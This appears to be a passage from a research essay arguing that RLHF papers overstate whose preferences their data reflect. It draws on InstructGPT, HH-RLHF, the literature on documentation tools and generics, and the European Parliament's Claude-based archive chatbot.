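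Saying who the annotators were lets readers compare them with the population they are interested in. Reporting only the number of annotators is not enough, because a few of them may have done most of the work, as in the early HH-RLHF data. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues report that the median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. With 233,319 comparisons in the dataset, even the busiest annotator probably supplied well under 1% of them.

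The number of comparisons can also overstate the amount of evidence. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, so one person's judgement of one prompt can look like 36 pieces of evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found the pairs from each ranking so closely related that a reward model overfitted when trained on them as separate, shuffled examples.

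The instructions given to annotators affect what "preferred" means. InstructGPT's researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user requested something dangerous, the same annotator could correctly choose the reply that complied when labelling training data and the reply that refused when doing the evaluation. Smaller changes in wording can matter too. Coyne gives the examples "Which best fits company policy?" and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" An annotator could answer both honestly and pick different outputs. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard, which makes those choices better evidence of what the annotators liked.

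When instructions are loose, annotators have to decide which principle matters most. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply tells the user to see a doctor and mentions a possible brain tumour, while another says the user is healthy and needs sleep. An annotator who cares most about involving experts would pick the first, and one who cares most about calming the user might pick the second. After analysing HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, they concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. How much is too much is debatable, but researchers should say when annotators had to rank the principles themselves, because the choices then reflect many individual rankings.

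A claim that people prefer a model's outputs also needs to include what they were compared with. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that helped it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%, though InstructGPT had not changed.

The tasks matter for a similar reason. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary. More than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. On the customers' prompts, both resulting models did slightly worse than a model trained only to imitate annotators' demonstrations. A model can therefore be good at following the instructions in an academic collection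 but less good at following customers' instructions.

Agreement rates are harder to interpret than they look. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reward models predicted their choices (72.4%). It would be easy to conclude that the reward models could not have done better, but that depends on how the disagreement is spread:

| Imagined annotators | How often two of them agree | Best accuracy a reward model could reach |
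|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 45% of comparisons, evenly split on the rest | 45% + half of 55% ≈ 73% | 73% |
| On every comparison, 84% favour the same output | 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% | 84% |

A reward model with 72% accuracy would be nearly as accurate as possible in the first case and about 12 points below the maximum in the second. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers need several labels for the same comparison, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one. With single labels, researchers can say that a reward model predicts an annotator about as well as another annotator would, but not that it has learned everything the annotators agree on.

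A calibrated claim goes no further than the tests support. The new InstructGPT annotators had not passed the screening test, so their judgements extend the result a little beyond the kind of people who labelled the training data, but not to customers. Their judgements also don't show whether the result holds for outputs unlike the ones they saw.

For some models, nobody outside the company that developed them could write a calibrated claim. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveyed what developers disclose about their preference data. For Google's Gemini models, it found no disclosure of how much data there was, whether Google had filtered it or, in any detail, how Google screened or trained annotators. Google's 2023 report on Gemini says the company trained reward models "to output rewards that align with human preferences as closely as possible". This isn't false, because it describes an aim,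 but readers can't tell whose preferences it refers to.

### Three sentences rewritten

The first of the three phrases below is from the abstract of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. The second describes HH-RLHF and is from *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests a way of training on comparisons divided among several parties. The third refers to labels from language models and is from *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically.

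| Data | Original wording | Calibrated version | Evidence that would justify the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | "training a model to optimize for human preferences" | We trained a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts that our contractors would choose. We hired about 80 of them and taught them our criteria. On one set of summaries, our reward model matched a contractor's choice 71% of the time, and two contractors matched 69% of the time. | A random sample of readers, with no training and no length limit on the summaries, usually prefers the model's summaries. |
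| HH-RLHF | "representative of the diverse, open-domain instructions that alignment methods must handle in practice" | HH-RLHF contains messages that paid annotators in the United States wrote to a chatbot. In about 27% of the comparisons they were trying to make it misbehave, and the "chosen" reply is the one they passed over. | The messages resemble a random sample of real requests to chatbots, and training methods rank in the same order on both. |
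| AI feedback | labels from language models "reliably reflect human preferences" | On 300 random samples, our language models made the same choice as our human annotators roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. | Agreement is as high with people outside the project and on every major kind of prompt, and the remaining disagreements don't lean in one direction. |

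The missing evidence for the first sentence would be fairly cheap to collect. If 1,000 randomly chosen readers each judged one pair of summaries and 65% preferred the model's summary, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The summaries would have to cover many posts, or the result would apply to only a few.

The second sentence claims too much about tasks rather than people. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* is right that HH-RLHF covers many everyday subjects, but a dataset could include every kind of request and still be unrepresentative, with far too many attacks and far too few questions about spreadsheets. The paper's experiment also used only 600 comparisons, 120 for each of five parties, and cut the text to 300 characters. If an annotator rejected a reply because of a mistake in its fifth sentence, the cut might have removed that mistake. The calibrated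 sentence should also mention the sample size and the shortened text if the paper draws conclusions about HH-RLHF as a whole from these results.

The third sentence has the most direct evidence, since the researchers compared the language models with people. With 300 samples, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers left out a few cases in which a language model did not follow the instructions and gave no valid score, so the figures slightly overstate how dependable the labels are. *TaP* also reports that the language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. The models are therefore consistent, but this may be because they share a bias. In a dataset with millions of automatic labels, even a small shared bias would affect many comparisons.

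### Do reporting tools change what researchers write?

Researchers have already designed several tools for recording this sort of information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a document giving its test results and recommended uses. It lists questions for a dataset's creators, from why they made it to who will maintain it. Several apply directly to preference data, including who collected the data and how they were paid, whether the sample represents a larger set, and what the dataset should not be used for.

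"Datasheets for Datasets" has no question that explicitly covers what instructions annotators received or how often they agreed. Creators of preference datasets would have to add such questions, and Gebru and colleagues expect people to adapt the list to their field. They also say that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that it is lacking.

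Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in the same year. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes these as the first specialised documentation for language research. Bender and Friedman suggested recording annotators' native language and socioeconomic status, among other details, which would help readers judge whose choices a dataset contains.

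Both tools describe data, whereas a "constraints on generality" statement, an idea from psychology, describes how far a paper's conclusions apply. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017), propose that the discussion section of every empirical paper identify and justify the populations to which its findings should apply, including populations of materials and procedures as well as people. For preference data, that would include the outputs annotators compared and the instructions they followed. A datasheet stays with the dataset, but each new paper would need its own generality statement, so the statement is better suited to papers that reuse somebody else's comparisons, where much of the overclaiming occurs.

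*Reusable Templates and Guides* cites a study of machine-learning projects in India, Africa and the United States in which poor documentation contributed to serious data problems in 20% of 53 cases. By early 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM had started testing datasheets with their product teams. While helping such teams, Gebru and colleagues noticed that the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread these questions through the rest of the form.

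People fill in such forms unevenly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets. The site asks for a "dataset card", a short document with suggested headings. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets had a non-empty card in July 2022. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 cards and found that 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, a natural place for a warning about annotators, accounted for 2.1% of the text. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) likewise found that popular datasets had the most information about how to use the data and very little about how people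 had produced it.

These studies measure whether documentation exists, not whether it makes later papers more accurate. HH-RLHF gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its creators explained that annotators in the harmlessness task picked the worse reply, but later papers left this out.

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether researchers who state limits make narrower claims. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* reviewed 533 studies from leading medical journals. In 335 of them, the researchers mentioned limits on how far their results would generalise, but they still made generalised claims in 175 (52%), compared with 110 (56%) of the other 198. Some of these claims may have been reasonable, since a drug that works in one country will often work in another. But only 27% of the papers with generalised claims reported anything about the study that would strengthen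 the case for generalising.

The InstructGPT announcement also has a careful section on whose preferences the model reflects, but it makes broader claims before and after that section. Adding a statement of limits can leave an overclaim uncorrected. Stating the limit in the same sentence as the claim is more likely to prevent an overclaim.

Journals can change some reporting habits. In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began encouraging authors to report effect sizes and estimates. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* compared its articles with those in another psychology journal and found that *Psychological Science* articles began using confidence intervals markedly more often. An editor can check for a confidence interval more easily than for an overbroad conclusion.

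*Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* examined 728 articles that the same journal published from 2019 to 2024. It found that authors became noticeably more restrained in the inferences they drew but still left out many demographic details about their participants. The study did not test whether "constraints on generality" statements caused this restraint, so there is still little evidence that these statements work.

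### Is precise wording unreadable?

A sentence containing all six items would be hard to read, and an abstract full of such sentences would be worse. But only the main claim needs to carry its most important limits, and the methods section can supply the rest. For InstructGPT, the main claim could be:

> About 40 contractors, whom we screened and instructed, preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from our customers. Contractors we had not screened made similar judgements, but we did not ask the customers which outputs they preferred.

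A reader who has never heard of RLHF could follow these three short sentences. Often a claim needs only a one-word change, from "human preferences" to "annotators' preferences". OpenAI's announcement uses the phrase "our labelers prefer" in one of its clearest sentences. The InstructGPT paper's title, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", names the data and the goal without mentioning values.

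The objection has more force when the data come from many sources. Nobody could describe in one sentence the people and language models behind Skywork-Reward-V2's 26 million comparisons. Its developers could still write "a mixture of human and machine labels from public datasets" and list the sources in a table. That would be less informative than describing a single group of annotators, but the mixed data are also less informative than data from a single group.

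### Can caution mislead too?

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against the opposite error, implying that AI systems are less capable than they are. In one of his examples, Jia and Liang (2017) altered a reading test in ways that fooled language models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

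A calibrated criticism of preference data, like a calibrated claim of success, specifies the dataset and models it covers. Critics could easily overgeneralize, for example by citing the HH-RLHF audit's refusal rates for GPT-2 as if they described chatbots released in 2026. Developers have collected a great deal of private preference data since 2022, and faults in the public datasets don't prove that the private ones share them.

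Bowman also discusses test sets made up only of questions a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test however capable it is. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF has a milder version of this problem. Annotators were trying to provoke harmful replies, so the share of harmful replies in the data doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have seen one.

Bowman mainly worries that researchers will lose credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about harm. Similarly, a developer whose reward model predicts users' choices well will probably dismiss a critic who says it has learned nothing about what people want, even when the critic points out that the model serves some groups badly.

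Bowman considers efforts to reduce hype compatible with efforts to reduce underclaiming. For preference data, both errors often come from treating an untested claim as settled. Ouyang and colleagues have no evidence either way on whether their customers would have judged InstructGPT as the annotators did. Saying that InstructGPT reflects only the tastes of the 40 people who trained it would be an underclaim, because its reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had not learned from almost as well as the choices of those they had.

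## Why does the broad wording persist?

In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their model reflected the preferences of a specific group of people, yet they used broader language in the abstract. They plainly knew the limits of their data, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A more charitable explanation is that specialists understand the limits without being told. Other possible causes are misleading names, scarce data and the rewards for sounding general. Experiments have examined whether specialists recognize the limits behind broad wording and whether readers reward it, but they used findings from psychology and medicine. The other explanations rest mostly on examples and conjecture.

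### When broad words do little harm

"Human values" may name the field's goal. A biologist who grows tumour cells in a dish can say she works on cancer, and nobody takes this as a claim to have cured a patient. Some alignment researchers explicitly separate the goal from their work. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Burns and colleagues write, "No need to solve human values". Burns and colleagues assume that researchers can align a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling philosophical questions about values.

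This defence works for introductions and research plans, but not when the name of the aim appears in a list of results, as in Anthropic's heading about the benefits of "Alignment with Human Values". If researchers used broad wording only to name their aim, it would rarely appear in the parts of papers that report findings. Somebody could test this by counting how often it appears there. The survey by Smart and colleagues didn't separate aims from results, so for now the evidence on both sides consists of individual sentences.

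Researchers who compare training algorithms have a different excuse, which is that the content of the data hardly matters to the comparison. Suppose they replaced every label in HH-RLHF with the output of an arbitrary rule, such as preferring the reply with more commas. If two algorithms still ranked in the same order, the human origin of the labels would have made no difference. The experiment would be sound, but the researchers would have no reason to mention human preferences in their conclusion. If the order changed, the content of the data did matter, and they would need to describe it properly. They can therefore be excused for leaving out details about annotators, but not for replacing those details with a claim about people in general.

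### Do specialists decode the shorthand?

A specialist who reads "human preferences" may silently replace it with "the annotators' choices". In that case the phrase is harmless shorthand among colleagues.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a research conclusion affects how widely readers think it applies. They showed 18 one-sentence conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each conclusion came in one of three forms. The first was a generic, a general statement in the present tense without a word such as "some" or "most", for example "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The second put the finding in the past tense, and the third added "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied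 on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

Psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower. Other scientists and others with advanced degrees did not differ significantly from laypeople, although each of these groups had only about 20 people. This suggests that people read findings more cautiously in their own field, and that a doctorate in another field may not help much.

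The paper presents the 0.32 and 0.48 as gaps on generics. But its simpler analysis, which assumes the gap is the same for every wording, gives almost identical figures. This suggests they are averages over all three forms. If so, the paper's other coefficients imply a gap on generics of about 0.1 points for psychologists and 0.4 for biomedical researchers, compared with about 0.6 for both groups on past-tense findings.

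On either reading of the figures, specialists and laypeople differed less over generics than over the past tense. The change of tense affected specialists more than laypeople. Psychologists apparently take a broader claim from a statement that people *do* something than from a statement that they *did* it. This counts against the shorthand defence, because a change of tense would hardly affect specialists if they automatically read a generic as a statement about the people studied.

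Alignment researchers may be better than other readers at understanding their field's phrases. One could test this by showing half of them an abstract about "human preferences" and the other half the same abstract with "annotators' preferences", then asking whom the findings cover. If both halves answered alike, the defence would hold for insiders. There is already some evidence against it, since specialists writing for other specialists described preference data as the "carriers of genuine human values". The defence also does not cover the lawyers, officials and journalists who read alignment papers.

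### Names that assume the conclusion

Researchers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of such "wishful mnemonics" among the field's fallacies, as the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

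The same remedy works for RLHF. If we call a reward model G0034, an accuracy test shows that G0034 gives the higher score to the reply labelled "chosen" in about three quarters of comparisons. That result includes everything the test measured, and nobody would infer from it that G0034 contains human values.

The column names in HH-RLHF may have misled people in this way. Anyone who sees a reply marked "chosen" will naturally suppose that an annotator chose it, which is false for the harmlessness half. Some later papers describe the data wrongly, but the researchers may not have read the original paper. An experiment could separate these causes by giving some researchers the file as it is and others a copy with neutral column names. McDermott was arguing from experience of the field, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

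Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt describe a related habit in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), where researchers use an established term to mean something else. One of their examples is "deconvolution", which originally meant undoing a mathematical operation called a convolution, but which deep-learning papers use for a different operation.

"Preference" has also acquired a second meaning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how developers can make preference data without asking anybody what they prefer. In one example, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem with this rule in the prompt and another without it, and the developer marks the first as chosen. Such pairs help teach a model to follow instructions, but "preference" here refers only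 to the format of the data. A reader who knows only the ordinary meaning could easily mistake success on this data for evidence that people like the model's replies. If outsiders turned out to understand the term correctly, this explanation would be much weaker.

"Alignment" may not have a definite technical meaning. In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues call it an "empty signifier", a term from political theory for a word that unites people because each of them can give it their own meaning. Smart and colleagues quote that paper's description of "alignment" as a "rhetorical placeholder for an aspirational conceptualisation". A company selling a chatbot and a researcher worried about human extinction can both support "alignment with human values", but a precise definition might force one of them to object.

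The survey by Smart and colleagues describes many papers that used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably, and one that did the same with "ideologies". It also describes a team that trained a model on a collection of Chinese laws and texts about morality, and another that tried to satisfy preferences including a taste for "humorous" and "sycophantic" replies.

These examples show that the words are vague, but not that researchers keep them vague to stay united. Researchers may just be repeating familiar phrases. Calling the words "empty" is also an exaggeration, since hardly anyone would call a chatbot aligned if it helped a user plan a murder. Better evidence would be a case in which researchers proposed a narrower term and others rejected it because it excluded them. If researchers adopted narrower terms without complaint, that would count against the explanation.

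### What new data costs

Ideally, researchers who want to know whose preferences a dataset contains would collect their own data, but few can afford to. Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparisons from a data company at about $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Some of the data from the early weeks is usually unusable. The companies' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

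New teams often use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model, a trend that Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans". They found papers that defended this choice by describing people as too expensive, too slow or unreliable about their own preferences.

Cost and secrecy could encourage broad wording by reducing contact between researchers and annotators. OpenAI's team answered annotators' questions in a chat room and held video calls with them, which would have reminded the team that particular people had made the choices. A researcher who just downloads a file of paired texts doesn't get that reminder.

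If the broad wording came mainly from writers' distance from data collection, teams that collected their own data would describe it more narrowly than teams that reused someone else's. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF and still wrote a heading about human values, so distance can't be the only cause. Comparing many papers would show how much it contributes.

Cost also explains missing evidence better than it explains broad wording, since writing "annotators' preferences" costs nothing. Some of the missing evidence is affordable too. At $2 a judgement, the test with 1,000 randomly chosen readers suggested earlier would cost $2,000, or 0.4% of a $500,000 contract. Secrecy is a stronger excuse than cost for leaving out details, but a company that can't publish its comparisons or instructions can usually still say that contractors made the choices.

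### Do readers reward general claims?

Researchers may write broadly because general findings sound more important. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles published in 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the articles' summaries, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). Maureen Callanan, one of the researchers, contrasted saying how the five-year-olds in one study behaved with saying how five-year-olds behave in general.

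In *How scientists communicate*, DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman also report that small differences in wording influenced how important readers judged findings to be. According to Peters and colleagues' summary of the experiments, undergraduates rated generics as more important and more widely applicable than past-tense versions. Adding "might" or "suggests" tended to weaken this impression, but adding "shows" or "demonstrates" often did not.

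A writer and a reader can also understand the same generic differently. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, note that people need little evidence to accept a generic and don't reject it because of exceptions. Yet in earlier experiments, undergraduates took generics to cover almost every member of a group. A researcher could believe that a method "aligns models with human preferences" after testing it with a few dozen annotators, and a reader could take the sentence to be about nearly everyone. The parallel is inexact because the experiments used whole sentences about groups, whereas "human preferences" is usually a phrase within a sentence.

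In newer data, writers appear to gain little from broad wording. Peters and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to read more about each finding, share it or use it. On the five-point scale, past-tense findings scored only 0.05 points lower than generics, and hedged findings 0.07 points lower. Participants also rated the past-tense versions 0.05 points more credible than the generics. Generics had a smaller advantage over the past tense among biomedical researchers than among laypeople, so they may help writers least with the kind of specialist who reviews their papers.

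An advantage of 0.05 points can't explain much unless writers greatly overestimate it. Neither study measured what researchers probably care about most, such as journal acceptance, citations and funding. Sending reviewers versions of an abstract that differ only in how broadly they are worded would test this directly. A narrow claim did the InstructGPT paper no visible harm. It became one of the most cited papers in the field, though it had much else in its favour.

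People don't seem to think generics are the best way to report a result. When Peters and colleagues asked which of four wordings would best communicate a typical finding, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. The split was similar among experts and laypeople. These preferences are hard to reconcile with the 89% of psychology summaries that used generic language, although that figure counts summaries containing any generic, while the survey asked about the best wording for a single finding.

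The published version of *Generics in science communication* suggests some reasons for the mismatch: generics are efficient, journals limit space, and scientists may unconsciously tend to generalise. Space is a poor explanation for the phrases discussed here, because "annotator preferences" is barely longer than "human preferences". OpenAI's web announcement of InstructGPT had no journal word limit and still used broad language at its beginning and end. An unconscious habit fits these cases better, but nobody has observed it directly in them.

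Language models may now reinforce the broad wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers to the same question, often with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts, and earlier research found that language models replaced qualified claims with generics when they summarised scientific texts. Researchers who draft abstracts with such tools could end up with broader claims than they intended, though newer models may behave differently. This influence can't explain the wording of papers from 2020 and 2022, which came out before ChatGPT.

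### The European Parliament's archive chatbot

People outside research may rely on broad wording when they make decisions. Smart and colleagues write that the European Parliament's choice of Anthropic's models for its archives "was based on Anthropic's claim that its Constitutional AI is value-aligned". Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges replies against written principles, and this feedback replaces some of the annotators' choices. Smart and colleagues add that such a claim has been enough for governments to accept the models as legally compliant.

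The chatbot, called "Ask the EP Archives" or Archibot, opened to the public in October 2024. It uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer questions about more than two million documents. The European Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2024*, the annual report on its archives, records 7,865 queries that year through the natural-language search.

Smart and colleagues cite a 2025 work by Kris Shrishak, one of their co-authors, for their statement. The same argument appears in the Irish Council for Civil Liberties article *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), which quotes documents the Parliament released on request. In one passage, the Parliament's archive unit writes that the constitutional approach ensures answers respect "the values provided by the Declaration of Human Rights". Another passage presents the approach as a way to reduce the risk of processing personal data, because the Claude models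 "are specifically trained to respect privacy".

The first passage presents an aim as a result. Anthropic took some of its principles from the UN declaration, but training a model on a principle doesn't guarantee that its answers follow it, so someone would have to test the answers. According to ICCL, the Parliament's test consisted of 30 questions in French. The article's example is about who was the first president of a European institution. Questions like this test historical accuracy, not respect for human rights.

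The quoted passages show that officials repeated the claim and treated it as a safeguard, but not that it decided the choice of model. ICCL's article suggests a more ordinary influence, the Parliament's existing use of Amazon's cloud service through a contract held by the European Commission. The Parliament chose Claude from Amazon's marketplace after comparing it with Amazon's own model, Titan, and had no direct contract with Anthropic.

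The two institutions' public accounts don't settle the matter. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* lists Constitutional AI among the chatbot's features and says it ensures "trustworthy and controlled use of AI technology". That promise is broad, but it differs from alignment with human values. The head of the archives, Ludovic Delépine, named different priorities at the launch. He said the Parliament needed to stay in control of the system and prevent anyone from extracting data for other purposes, according to Davies (2024) in *An AI tool is making the European Parliament’s history easier to understand*. ICCL points out that the remark about control comes from a promotional video for Anthropic.

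Delépine (2025), in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, explains that the European Parliament's chatbot searches the archive, keeps up to eight of the best matches and has the language model answer from those. Delépine relies on this search to keep the answers accurate, and mentions "constitutional AI" only once, without giving it as a reason for choosing Claude. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that the Parliament has since built a platform for its own staff that also offers models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, so it evidently doesn't insist on Constitutional AI everywhere.

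"Based on" therefore overstates the evidence, and the remark about governments generalises from one parliament's archive unit. A record of why officials preferred Claude to Titan could show whether the claim about values influenced them. More seriously, ICCL reports that after choosing Claude, the Parliament opened the chatbot to the public without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment. If that is right, officials accepted a description of how Claude was trained instead of checking how the chatbot would handle personal data.
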